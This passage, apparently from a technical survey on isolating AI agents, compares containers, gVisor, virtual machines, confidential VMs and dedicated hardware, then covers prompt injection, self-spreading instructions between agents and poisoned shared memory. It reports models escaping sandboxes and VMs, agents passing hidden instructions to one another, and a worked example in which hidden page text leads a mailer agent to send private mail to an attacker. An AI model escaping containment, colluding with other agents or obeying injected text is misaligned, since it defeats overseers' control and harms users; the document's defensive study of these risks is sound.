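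Browsers used to depend on this kind of boundary to keep websites apart. Scripts from different sites could run in one process, and the language's rules stopped each from reading the other's data. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in January 2018, showed that such rules don't guarantee confidentiality. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and starting on them early. A processor can guess that a safety check will pass, begin a forbidden read, and discard the result when the check fails. The program never receives the value directly, but the discarded work leaves traces in the processor's caches, and a program can sometimes recover the value from them by measuring small differences in timing.

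Browser makers first responded by making the clocks available to scripts less precise. Later in 2018, Chrome began putting each site in its own process by default on desktop computers, and Firefox did so in 2021. This keeps one site's secrets out of the address space where another site's script runs. Separate processes use more memory and don't remove every processor side channel, because they still run on the same hardware and rely on fixes in the kernel and the processor.

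A supervisor that runs the coder's programs in WebAssembly and keeps the mail credential in the same process depends on a boundary that browser developers no longer trust to protect secrets. The boundary is still good protection against a coder's mistakes, but if the coder might run a hostile package, the credential belongs in another process.

### Containers share the kernel

A container is one or more processes that the kernel runs with their own namespaces, resource limits and system-call filter. It also has its own files, which come from a packaged image. The coder can install software in its container without changing the user's system, and it sees only the host folders that someone exposes.

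All of these restrictions depend on one kernel, which also serves the host and every other container. The gVisor project, whose sandbox is described below, warns that a program confined in this way is one system call away from compromising the host. The filter reduces the possible routes, but an attack through a permitted call can still succeed. A filter that suits most programs has to permit most calls, and writing one for a specific program takes work. Tailoring a filter to the coder is hard because nobody knows in advance which programs it will write.

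The trusted computing base is the whole host kernel, the container software and the configuration. A configuration mistake can defeat the isolation even if the kernel and container software work correctly. An agent has a fairly direct way out of a container that has full administrator privileges, write access to important host folders, or access to the Docker service's control socket.

Agents can find these ways out. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced a public benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench. The first models tested on it often escaped from misconfigured containers but failed the hardest tasks. The UK AI Security Institute reported those early results in March 2026 in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*. Soon afterwards a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded at least once on every public task,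 although it had a much larger computing budget and did not succeed on every attempt.

The researchers planted a known weakness in each container, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a well-maintained container fails, but it does make careless settings and missing updates much harder to excuse. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor boundary as the minimum, with containers inside it.

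Containers can leak information even when no program escapes from them. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (Abudraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak through the page cache, where Linux keeps the contents of recently read files so that the next read is faster. Containers started from the same image share one cached copy of its unchanged files. A program in one container can time its own reads of these files to infer which ones another container has used recently. The researchers used this method to distinguish several broad kinds of activity on a WordPress site and its database.

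In the assistant, the coder might learn that the mailer had just loaded a particular library, but not what the user's mail said. Two cooperating agents could use the timing signal to pass messages, and Abudraham and colleagues cite earlier research that built such covert channels between containers from the same shared files. Abudraham and colleagues found the signal in Docker, in gVisor and in some virtual-machine setups, but storage that bypassed the host's cache weakened or removed it. Whether the agents' files share a cache on the host matters here at least as much as the type of sandbox.

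Containers are also slower to start than plain processes. In Wang and Zheng's tests, Docker took roughly a quarter of a second to run a trivial command, about 44 times as long as Sandlock. Redis reached about 76% of its normal throughput in Docker. Wang and Zheng make Sandlock, which competes with Docker, but they also report that Sandlock delayed small network messages while Docker added no delay. The start-up time is negligible for a coder that works in one container all day, but it adds up if the supervisor creates a new container for each short command.

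### gVisor puts a second kernel in between

gVisor addresses the container's main weakness, direct access to the host's kernel. It runs a second kernel, called the Sentry, as an ordinary program between the agent and the host. When the coder's program makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry does the work. A program that asks for its own process number, for example, gets an answer from the Sentry's records, and the host kernel never sees the request. For requests that need the host, such as reading a file there, the Sentry makes its own calls from a short permitted list. A helper process, the Gofer, provides access to files.

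The Sentry passes no call straight through to the host kernel, so a malformed request that would trigger a bug in Linux normally reaches the Sentry's code instead. The Sentry is written in Go, which prevents many common memory errors, and the host also confines it with filters and namespaces. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, an attacker must exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel to break out, and the two share no code.

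That is a strong argument that gVisor resists attacks through system calls, but other attacks bypass both layers. gVisor's *Security Model* states that the sandbox generally doesn't protect against hardware side channels and relies on the host for this. The sandbox also relies on the host's control groups to stop a program from exhausting resources, and operators have to set network rules separately. The trusted computing base still includes the Gofer, the parts of the host kernel that the Sentry can reach, and the software that launches containers, since a flaw in that software could start the coder without gVisor. An attacker who takes over an agent inside the sandbox can do everything the sandbox's configuration allows without breaking out.

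How much gVisor slows a program depends on what the program does. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown for pure computation, because the program's instructions run directly on the processor. Programs that make many system calls and do little work between them slow down most, although most of the guide's tests use an older method of intercepting calls that is slower than the current default. The Sentry also has to implement each kernel feature itself, and a program that needs a feature the Sentry lacks won't run properly.

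Two reports from real deployments suggest that gVisor's overhead is usually tolerable. *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant*, published by gVisor (2021), reports that after much optimisation, 70% of the applications that the Chinese financial-technology company Ant ran in gVisor had less than 1% overhead, and another 25% had less than 3%. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, reports a delay of 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for the model's response. Reading files in sequence took about 20 to 40% longer. gVisor would probably slow the coder most when it installs packages with thousands of small files, and least when it draws the chart.

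### Three agents in gVisor

*Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, April 2026) describes a whole multi-agent system isolated with gVisor. The system ran three agent programs (OpenClaw, PicoClaw and Hermes Agent) on one machine, each in its own sandbox with its own files. Hermes Agent ran the code it wrote in a further sandbox, separate from the agent's own core. An agent could have administrator rights inside its sandbox without having them on the host.

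Perot and Chen describe the setup as contrived, but it makes the remaining connections easy to see. All three agents shared a language model server, a set of graphics processors and a room on one chat server, and their sandboxes ran on the same host kernel. If the model server mixed up two requests, the sandboxes would not prevent the resulting leak. The chat room was a permitted channel, so an agent that read a hostile page could pass its text to the other two.

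Some of the sharing came from the demonstration's settings, which turned off authentication for OpenClaw's control page and let OpenClaw accept messages from anyone and join any room it was invited to. Perot and Chen tell readers not to use these settings in a real deployment. With them, strangers who can reach the chat server can give the agent instructions, however strong the sandbox is.

An intact sandbox may do little to limit an agent with open network access. In the demonstration, OpenClaw took a screenshot of a web page, but its interface could not display the image, so it uploaded the picture to a public image-hosting service and replied with the link. The picture showed gVisor's website, so no harm was done. Had it shown the user's inbox, private mail would have been on a third party's server without any attack or sandbox escape.

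Perot and Chen conclude that gVisor is "necessary, but not sufficient" for autonomous agents. "Necessary" seems too strong, since a virtual machine can also keep an agent away from the host's kernel. They are right that gVisor isn't sufficient, because it doesn't determine which tools, files and credentials go into which sandbox.

Credentials are the clearest example. In the demonstration, the GitHub token for PicoClaw goes into a configuration file that the agent's sandbox can read. Anyone who takes over that agent can copy the token and use it elsewhere, even after the operator shuts down the sandbox. For practical systems, Perot and Chen recommend keeping credentials and the policy engine outside the sandbox that holds the agent's core. In the assistant, a small separate program would hold the mail credential and send each message at the mailer's request. A compromised mailer could still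 request a harmful email, but it couldn't copy the credential, and the separate program could block messages to any recipient the user hadn't approved.

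## What do virtual machines and separate hardware add?

gVisor runs its second kernel as an ordinary program on the host. A virtual machine (VM) gives each agent a complete operating system, called the guest, with help from the processor. The hypervisor on the host controls the real memory, processor time and devices that the guest can use. If the coder finds a bug in the guest's kernel and takes it over, it controls that guest and nothing else, unless it can also get through the hypervisor.

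### How a hypervisor separates kernels

A VM adds a second step to the translation of memory addresses. The guest's kernel translates a program's virtual address v into what the guest treats as physical memory, and the hypervisor's table translates the result into real memory:

real address = H(G(v))

An attacker who controls the guest's kernel can rewrite G, but only the hypervisor can change H, and the processor applies H to every memory access. If the coder's H and the mailer's H map to separate memory, nothing the coder puts in G can produce an address that holds the mail credential.

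Most of the guest's instructions run directly on the processor. When the guest tries something that needs the host, the processor pauses it and passes control to the hypervisor. Disks and network cards need more software. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the common Virtio design, in which the guest writes a request into shared memory and signals the host, where a program reads the request and carries it out.

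Even with a virtual machine, some host software still processes input that the agent controls. Nagashima (2026), in *Coding Agents in KVM*, describes a typical Linux setup in which KVM, part of the host's kernel, runs the guest, and a program called QEMU emulates the guest's hardware. When the coding agent downloads a package, its network traffic passes through the guest's kernel, QEMU's emulated network card and the host's own network code. A bug in QEMU's emulated card or the host's network code could let the agent escape the virtual machine. Nagashima's trusted computing base includes the physical machine, its firmware, the host kernel with KVM, QEMU, the management tools and the user.

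A virtual machine still exposes less of the host than a container does, because the guest's own kernel handles most system calls and the host receives only what the guest passes on.

A microVM reduces the exposure further by leaving out devices whose bugs an attacker could exploit. QEMU can imitate a wide range of computer hardware, including displays and sound cards. Firecracker, a microVM program that Amazon built for its cloud services, offers little beyond a network connection, a disk and a text console. The coder doesn't need a sound card to draw a chart. But Firecracker also relies on KVM, so the host's kernel remains in the trusted computing base.

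### One VM for all the agents, or one each

A single VM around the whole assistant leaves the three agents exposed to one another. They share the guest's kernel, so the coder can read the mailer's memory if it takes over that kernel. It may not need a kernel bug to do this, because people often give a coding agent administrator rights inside its VM to install software.

| If this happens | One VM for all three | One VM each |
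|---|---|---|
| The coder takes over its guest's kernel | It controls the reader and the mailer | It controls only its own VM |
| The coder uses all the memory it can get | All three agents stall | The coder stalls |
| The coder escapes to the host | It can reach everything on the host | It can reach everything on the host, including the other VMs |
| The reader passes on a hostile instruction | The mailer receives it | The mailer receives it |

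Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents, uses one microVM per sandbox. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, each microVM has its own kernel and network, and sandboxes can't communicate directly. The agent has administrator rights inside its VM, and Docker relies on the hypervisor alone to contain it. Outgoing traffic goes through a proxy on the host, which applies the network rules and adds credentials to requests for AI services, so the credentials never enter the VM.

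Several paths to the host stay open by design. With the default command, the agent can read and write the user's current folder, which may hold files that run automatically when the user later builds or commits the project. Programs in the VM can also write text to the user's clipboard, and they can use a forwarded SSH agent, a program that holds login keys, to sign in without seeing the keys. Some tool servers run on the host, outside the VM. If two sandboxes mount the same folder, they can communicate through it even though their networks are separate.

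Nagashima recommends at least one VM per project, but the software, KVM-Agent, doesn't enforce this, and projects in the same VM are exposed to one another. KVM-Agent can also spread work over several VMs. A manager VM logs in to worker VMs with administrator rights, so a compromised manager controls its workers, even though each has its own kernel and may run on a different computer. In the assistant, if the coder could read a login key for the mailer's VM, putting them in separate VMs would no longer isolate the mailer from the coder.

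Restrictions inside a VM are also weak against an agent with administrator rights there. KVM-Agent's guest starts with a firewall that blocks access to local devices, but Nagashima points out that such an agent can switch it off. A network rule that must still hold after the guest is compromised has to run on the host, as Docker's proxy does.

Each VM needs its own operating system, with its own memory and updates. Some hosts can't run VMs at all. When Willison (2026) had Claude test a microVM tool inside the web version of Claude Code, the tool failed to start because that environment was itself a Firecracker VM and didn't allow another layer of virtualization. A developer who rents such an environment may have to ask the provider for separate VMs or settle for containers inside one.

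Companies choose different isolation levels for different products. Willison lists gVisor for Anthropic's chat website, operating-system limits for Claude Code on a user's own computer, and a full VM for Cowork, its desktop agent. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI red team, recommends virtualization but doesn't require it. Its mandatory controls limit network access and block writes to configuration files and to anything outside the workspace. That ranking makes sense because the guidance mainly addresses agents misled by hostile text, and such an agent can do a lot of damage without attacking a kernel.

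### A capable model against an ordinary VM

In August 2026 the security company Trail of Bits described a test in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* in which one of its staff told GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of a VM. The company says the tester had early access to the model and used the type of VM they normally relied on for sandboxing. The VM ran under KVM and QEMU on a Linux development machine. To succeed, the model had to read a particular file on the host.

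The article counts three escapes, but in the first, the attack froze the host before the model had read the file. The tester expected that a little more work would have turned this crash into an escape. After the tester updated the host's kernel, the model escaped using bugs that the software's developers had already fixed, though the fixes hadn't reached the tester's version of Linux. The tester then rebuilt QEMU and its networking library from the latest source code and left out features the VM didn't need. The model escaped again, using three previously unknown bugs and one that the distribution had not yet fixed. It worked for about 12 hours with little help other than someone restarting the machine when it froze.

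The tester then tested the model against Firecracker. The model froze the host again, through kernel bugs that the developers had already fixed, but it didn't escape. The freeze would have stopped all three agents if they had been running on that host, so the attack broke availability but not confidentiality or integrity. The tester thinks the model might have escaped with more time, and the article doesn't give the length of the attempt.

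One person ran the test on one machine, without repeated trials, so it gives no success rate. The agent program also ran on the host and logged in to the VM from there. The tester accepted this because the VM was likely to crash and because a finished exploit could be checked for cheating. But an agent that starts outside the VM may learn about the host's software more easily than one confined from the beginning.

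The host had its protections against processor side channels turned off, which many operators would never do. The model found this and tried to exploit it, but the results were too unreliable to use, so this weakness doesn't account for the two real escapes. The age of the Linux distribution matters more, because both escapes relied at least partly on missing fixes.

The test is still strong evidence against the common assumption that a model with these skills will stay inside a default VM on an occasionally updated host. It provides much less evidence about a microVM on a current kernel, and the comparison with Firecracker is encouraging mainly because the same model had just defeated the larger target.

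### Confidential VMs and Airlock

In an ordinary VM, the host controls H and can read the guest's memory. An agent that escapes to the host can therefore reach the supervisor, even if the supervisor runs in another VM, and could then rewrite the policy or delete the logs. In a confidential VM, the processor and a small layer of trusted firmware control access to the guest's memory instead, and the host can only supply memory and processor time.

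Airlock, a design by researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, uses two confidential VMs. One holds the agent with its tools and sub-agents. The other, the Airlock VM, holds the supervisor, the credentials and the logs. Abdollahi and colleagues explain that putting the agent and supervisor in a single confidential VM would protect both from the host but leave the supervisor exposed to the agent.

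Suppose the coder in such a system needs to download a package. It has no network card, so its request goes through memory that only the two VMs share. The supervisor checks the destination against the user's policy, opens the connection from the Airlock VM and passes the data back. If the request needs a credential, the agent supplies a fake one, and the supervisor substitutes the real one only for an approved destination. File requests go through a similar route to a file server in the Airlock VM, which checks each one.

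The threat model is unusually demanding. The attacker may control the agent's VM, including its kernel, and the host's operating system and hypervisor, and the compromised VM and host may cooperate. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the processor and firmware work as specified, that the user has chosen a suitable policy, and that everything in the Airlock VM handles hostile requests correctly. That VM contains a complete Linux kernel, the supervisor, the policy engines and the file server. The agent can reach this software only through two virtual devices, which limits its opportunities for attack, but the design still requires trusting a lot of code.

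Under these assumptions, Airlock guarantees that

- the agent's file and network requests remain subject to the policy even after the agent takes over its own VM;
- the agent can't directly read credentials kept in the Airlock VM;
- the host can't read or alter what passes between the two VMs;
- log entries already sent to an outside ledger survive even if the Airlock VM later falls.

The log guarantee has a gap of a few seconds. File accesses and some network requests can proceed before the ledger records them, so an attacker who takes over the Airlock VM could erase the records of the most recent ones. New encrypted web connections wait until the ledger has recorded them. The processor can produce attestation, a signed report of the software a VM started with, but this doesn't prove that the software is still uncompromised.

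Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, denial of service and the misuse of services that the policy allows. If the policy lets the mailer use the mail provider, Airlock won't stop the mailer from sending a harmful email. The design reduces covert channels but doesn't eliminate them. An agent that cooperates with a hostile host could still signal through the timing of certain device requests or competition for the processor.

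Airlock doesn't separate sub-agents either, because they run in the same VM as their parent. If the reader, the coder and the mailer all ran in that VM, the supervisor would be safe from them, but the mailer wouldn't be safe from the coder. Separating them would take a confidential VM for each agent, plus an Airlock VM for each, because the design pairs the two.

No commercial processor had the necessary Arm features when Abdollahi and colleagues built Airlock. They tested its functions in an emulator and its speed on a Radxa development board that imitates the missing features in software, so the speed results are approximate. They expect lower overhead on processors that have the features, but nobody can check that yet.

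| Measurement on the board | Without Airlock | With Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds |
| Part of that time spent on local work | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
| Round trip for a 256-kilobyte message | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |

The task times come from 12 tasks, each run six times. Most of that time was spent waiting for the language model, so a 33% rise in local work lengthened the whole task by only 7%. The 7% is a rough figure because the agent took a different number of steps from run to run. Disk-heavy tasks finished slightly faster with Airlock, probably because the agent happened to take fewer steps. Sending records to the outside ledger brought the average to 95.0 seconds, mainly because each new encrypted connection added a wait of about a quarter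 of a second.

Throughput for bulk data transfer between the VMs fell by 51 to 70%. Most file operations lost 14% or less, but when a program waited for each small write to reach the disk before continuing, a write took 2.5 times as long. The paper's abstract gives the loss in file performance as under 15%, which leaves out these writes. The delay might slow a database but wouldn't affect the coder's chart.

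These numbers all measure speed. The evaluation didn't include an agent trying to break out, so the security case rests on the design and the researchers' analysis. Airlock's design is still the clearest answer here to the kind of escape Trail of Bits reported, because it places the supervisor beyond the reach of both agent and host. An agent that reached the host would not get the policy, the credentials or the old logs.

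### What agents leave behind on shared hardware

Two VMs on one computer have separate memory but may share a processor core, either in turns or at the same time. The core's caches and predictors hold traces of recent work, so timing differences can leak information between VMs, as they did between websites in the Spectre attacks.

Operators can reduce side-channel leaks by giving each VM its own cores, clearing a core's internal state before another VM uses it, and keeping the processor's protections on. These measures slow the system somewhat, and dedicated cores may still share a larger cache and the connection to memory. Nagashima lists side channels among KVM-Agent's remaining risks, and Airlock's guarantees don't fully cover them, even with confidential VMs.

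Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most language models, have leaked data more directly. Programs on a GPU keep intermediate results in a small, fast area called local memory. In January 2024 the security researchers Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf disclosed a flaw they named LeftoverLocals. Some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination didn't clear local memory between programs, so a second program could read what the first had left there without having to infer anything from timing. On one AMD card the researchers recovered enough data to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user.

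The attacker in LeftoverLocals had to run code on the same GPU as the victim. Sending prompts to a model server wasn't enough, so a coder that uses a commercial model over the internet couldn't have used the flaw against the mailer. The danger is greater if the user runs the model at home and lets the coder run its own programs on the same GPU. The coder's VM might then read fragments of the mailer's conversation from the GPU, even if the VM is well separated in ordinary memory.

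The manufacturers released fixes for affected products, though AMD's is a mode that an administrator has to turn on. LeftoverLocals no longer works on a system with these fixes installed and enabled, but the conditions that made it possible are still common because GPUs are expensive and owners want to share them. Some data-centre GPUs can be split into partitions with their own memory and computing units, which separates users better than letting their programs take turns on the whole card. Assigning a whole GPU to one agent avoids simultaneous sharing, but the card must still be cleared before the next agent uses it.

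Denying agents direct access to the GPU is safer but slower. KVM-Agent's standard setup gives the guest no direct access to physical devices, so a model inside the VM runs on the CPU. Alternatively, a model server can have sole access to the GPU and accept only prompts from the agents. The operator then has to trust the server to keep requests separate, which brings back the risk of cache leaks and mix-ups that logical separation has to prevent.

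### Guillotine and separate processor cores

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes running the model and the hypervisor on separate processor hardware. It assumes that the model may study its confinement in order to escape. In an ordinary VM, the guest and hypervisor run on the same cores, so such a model could learn how its sandbox works from traces the hypervisor leaves in the caches.

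Guillotine runs the model on one set of cores and the hypervisor on another, each with its own caches and memory. The model's cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory, so the model cannot reach that memory through any address. The hypervisor's cores do have a connection to the model's hardware, and can pause a model core, read and change its memory, wipe its caches or switch it off.

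The model can't use a network card, disk or GPU directly. It writes each request into shared memory and signals a hypervisor core, which checks the request and communicates with the device. This gives the hypervisor a complete record of what the model sends and receives, and the hardware limits how often the model can signal so that it can't overload the hypervisor. Mickens and colleagues also want a mathematical proof that the hypervisor's software is free of certain kinds of error. Such a proof is more realistic for a small program than for Linux.

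A Guillotine system has six states. It starts in normal operation, and operators can tighten its restrictions, cut all its inputs and outputs, power it down and disconnect its cables, damage the cables so that someone must replace them, or destroy the equipment, for instance by flooding the data centre. Three of the seven administrators must agree to tighten the confinement, and five must agree to relax it. If the hypervisor and the control console lose contact, the system goes offline.

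Guillotine has been designed but not built. It would need new processors, and Mickens and colleagues do not measure the overhead of routing every GPU request through the hypervisor. They also do not specify how to recognise a misbehaving model, although the detector is part of the trusted computing base and cutting cables works only if the problem is detected in time.

The design also confines a model but largely leaves out the agents built around it. Guillotine prevents the model from creating new executable code on its own cores, so the coder's programs would have to run on another machine, which would need its own isolation. If one model served all three agents, separate cores would not keep the reader's text out of the mailer's context. Guillotine hypervisors also refuse connections from each other, to prevent models from improving one another, so three agents on three such machines would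 need an intermediary to work together.

### A computer for each agent

An operator can get much of this separation today by putting each agent on its own computer. The reader, the coder and the mailer then share no kernel, memory, processor cache or GPU. If the coder takes over its whole operating system, it still has no hypervisor to attack and no other agent's data on the machine. It also can't use up memory that the mailer needs.

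With separate computers, isolation depends on the links between them. Nagashima notes that a dedicated machine removes the escape from guest to host but doesn't restrict network access or protect credentials stored on the machine. If all three computers are on one home network and accept the same password, the coder can log in to the mailer's computer without unusual skill. The computers may also share a model server or storage service, and anything one agent can change there may affect the others.

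A narrow link keeps more of the benefit of separation. The coder could pass its chart to the mailer through a small relay computer that accepts only image files under a certain size. When stricter isolation is needed, engineers use hardware that carries data in only one direction, so the mailer can receive charts but can't send private mail back by the same path. One-way hardware has the same strengths and weaknesses as the one-way messages described earlier.

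Separate computers are harder to repair than VMs. A host can delete a compromised VM and start a clean copy within minutes, whereas someone has to reinstall a physical machine from outside. An agent with full control of the hardware might also have altered its firmware, and those changes can survive a reinstallation. Giving each agent its own computer is expensive when a supervisor starts dozens of short-lived agents, although three old laptops might be enough for a small research group.

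### Are better sandboxes enough?

In 2026, agents from several AI companies reached real systems, which started an argument about how much to expect from any of these levels. Some security specialists see these incidents as ordinary failures with known remedies. The chief executive of Coder, a company that sells development environments, writes in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that many sandboxes are badly built and that the OpenAI incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured one. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but others hold similar views. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes that a freely available model from 2025 with suitable tools could have done the same in most networks, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes.

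Trail of Bits concludes that an off-the-shelf VM offers a capable agent "too much attack surface". Even a display adds code that the agent can attack. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes that conclusion in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* and comments that a VM "won't work". Abdollahi and colleagues also argue that existing software sandboxes are not sufficient, and they cite the recent escapes as their reason for moving the supervisor behind a hardware boundary.

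The Trail of Bits test partly supports both sides. Installing updates promptly would have prevented the first real escape, which supports the view that maintenance is the problem. The second escape came after a rebuild from the latest QEMU source and used three previously unknown bugs, and advice to configure the VM properly is a poor answer to such bugs. But removing unneeded devices is also a matter of configuration, and the much smaller Firecracker withstood the test. Schneier's verdict is fair for the VM that the tester attacked but too broad to cover every kind of VM.

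The disagreement is partly about how many usable bugs remain once an operator has removed everything unnecessary, which one unsuccessful run against Firecracker can't settle. If few remain, developers can use the same models as attackers to find and fix them first. But if new ones keep turning up, an attacker needs only one before its fix reaches users, and the tester's experience suggests that can take a long time.

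Both sides would agree on much of the practical advice. Trail of Bits recommends a small hypervisor, prompt updates, few credentials, monitoring, limited running time and a fresh environment for each job. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. A stronger boundary mainly reduces the likelihood, while keeping the mail credential out of the coder's VM, and preferably off its host, limits the damage if the boundary fails.

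The cryptographer Matthew Green takes up the same dispute in a September 2026 post, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, in which he describes himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. His account of the OpenAI incident includes evidence for both sides. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the one service they were allowed to reach, but OpenAI also rebuilt an affected machine without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

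In a later passage that Willison quotes, Green describes a danger that neither better maintenance nor a smaller hypervisor would remove. OpenAI's isolated agents left instructions for one another in the shared package service, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green argues that if personal agents exchange email and shared documents in the same way, they have what is needed for a worm, a malicious program or message that spreads itself from one system to the next. He adds that nobody has yet seen such self-copying instructions outside a laboratory. Such a worm could travel from the reader to the mailer as an ordinary message, even if each had its own computer.

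## Which attacks get through without breaking the boundary?

Suppose the reader, the coder and the mailer each run on their own computer. The machines share no disk, kernel or processor, and a supervisor on a fourth machine passes messages between them. The user asks the system to chart last month's electricity prices and send the chart to a colleague, Ana.

A page the reader opens contains text that a person wouldn't see. The text claims that the publisher must receive a copy of any correspondence that uses its figures. The reader takes this for a licence condition and puts it in the summary. The supervisor delivers the summary to the mailer, as its rules allow. The mailer then uses its assigned credential to send the user's recent exchange with Ana to the attacker's address.

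All the isolation mechanisms worked as designed. The attacker never ran code on any of the machines, read the mailer's memory or obtained the credential. But private mail went to a stranger, so containment failed.

Security engineers call the mailer in this situation a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested how easily this happens in three open-source agent frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT). Their hostile content imitated the status reports that help a system decide which agent should act next. Averaged across models, a malicious web page got these systems to run the attacker's code 45 to 64% of the time, while older injection attacks almost never did.

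Refusals by individual agents didn't reliably stop attacks. In one run, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code, but another agent wrote some as an example with a warning not to execute it, and the system executed it. Triedman and colleagues add that running the whole system in a container still leaves the passwords, mail and files inside the container exposed.

### Instructions carried in messages

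In the example, the system loses integrity first, because text from an untrusted page determines who receives an email. It then loses confidentiality when the mailer sends the private exchange. A stronger boundary between the reader and the mailer wouldn't prevent either loss as long as the mailer accepts the reader's messages.

The control is to limit what a message can contain and influence. The reader agent could return only a table of dates and prices, and the supervisor could reject anything else. Recipients would come only from the user's request. A hostile page could still supply false prices, but it couldn't add a recipient.

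Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested several controls on a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. Signing each message and recording its origin reduced the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. Checking messages at every agent's boundary reduced the success rate of attacks through tool results from 43% to 9.5%. Restricting each agent to the tools for its role stopped every attempt in the test to use a tool outside that role.

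The signing result is hard to apply to the assistant. Paul and Nandy explain that injected instructions can't forge a valid signature, but a misled reader is the real sender, so its hostile summary would carry a valid signature. The record of origin is more useful because the supervisor can use it to prevent anything derived from a web page from setting a recipient.

The paper's numbers also need some caution. The tests used older models and a fixed set of attack texts, and the paper reports the highest attack success rate among three models. It gives an overall rate of 4.2% with all defences in place, but the rates for the separate categories average 3.2% when weighted as the paper describes.

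### How far instructions spread between agents

A hostile instruction can include a command to copy it to other agents. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) gave an early demonstration with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one experiment, agents processed a document in sequence. Instructions that copied themselves kept spreading even when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, though their success rate was about 20% lower than when agents shared the full history. Under the same restriction, attacks that did not copy themselves struggled to compromise more than two agents.

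The second experiment simulated a town in which agents met in random pairs. Lee and Tiwari compromised one agent at the start by replacing its instructions. The new instruction reached all 10 agents in a small town by turn 4.7 on average, and all 20 in a larger one by turn 6.3. These agents had no real work to do and no human readers, so the speeds are mostly of historical interest.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested real software, running several copies of OpenClaw that shared no files or session data and could communicate only through a message relay. An attack counted as successful if the victim saved the instruction, acted on it after a restart and then passed it on. Across 2,250 trials on five models, 63% of attacks succeeded, with rates from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5.

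Instructions spread less far when each agent had to write out the text for the next. The wording became vaguer, and a chain reached an average of 3.0 agents out of a possible five. The average was 4.8 when agents instead recommended an add-on containing the instruction, because every victim installed an identical copy.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the growth of an outbreak from the number of agents k that each infected agent contacts per cycle and the probability p that an attack succeeds:

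new infections per infected agent = k × p

With five contacts, this gives 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. Before any clean-up, an outbreak grows if the number is above 1, so with five contacts p would have to fall below 20% to stop it. This projection assumes that all agents are equally vulnerable and well connected. The test channel also lacked the ordinary traffic and human readers that might slow an attack or expose it.

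Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The researchers sent one message to one agent. It reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed private data that it could legitimately access. The message circulated for more than twelve minutes and used over 100 model calls, until the agents reached their action limits. This case study is too small to give an infection rate, but it shows that an action limit can protect availability when nothing else stops the message.

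Experimental results differ on how much the choice of model matters. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports success rates of 0.61 to 0.72 for prompt injection on three models, where the hostile text passed through four to six steps. The type of attack affected the result more than the choice of model did. In AgentWorm, however, the gap between models was 44 percentage points.

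Some agents resist these attacks. In an *Agents of Chaos* (2026) case study, an agent refused to broadcast hostile instructions to others, including when the instructions came in an image. Microsoft Research reports that in a simulated marketplace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to injections that worked on GPT-4o and smaller models.

But resistance in one setting may not carry over to another. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) placed the same hostile text in three parts of a coding task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the text 2.2% of the time when it was in an ordinary file, 57.8% when it was in a log, and 97.8% when a service returned it as an error message. A coding agent can't ignore error messages, because it has to read them to do its job.

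Fu and colleagues tested ten attacks on five models and succeeded in 94.8% of 3,000 trials. The rate fell to 61.3% for Codex and 58.7% for Claude Code, which are finished products with more protection. Generic warnings in the prompt did little to stop the attacks. Explicit prohibitions worked better but also made agents refuse legitimate work. These results are a good reason to choose a resistant model, but they don't justify claiming that the mailer will ignore every hostile message.

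### Poisoned shared memory

Unlike a message, which affects the current task, a saved note can affect tasks that start weeks later. Suppose the reader finds a page that falsely claims Ana has a new email address, and saves the claim to a memory store that all three agents use. The mailer may later look up Ana's address and get the false one. The memory has lost its integrity, even though the store returned exactly what the reader saved.

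Hostile text can also influence which memories an agent recalls. Lee and Tiwari's agents ranked memories partly by an importance score that a language model assigned. Adding a request for a high score to the hostile text raised its average score from 1.94 to 10 out of 10 with GPT-4o. Without the higher score, the infection died out after three turns.

Agents don't seem to clean up such text on their own. Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and the planted instruction was still in the startup file after every restart, though it didn't always run. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that undoing a compromise becomes much harder once agents share memory. The operator has to find the original note and everything other agents derived from it.

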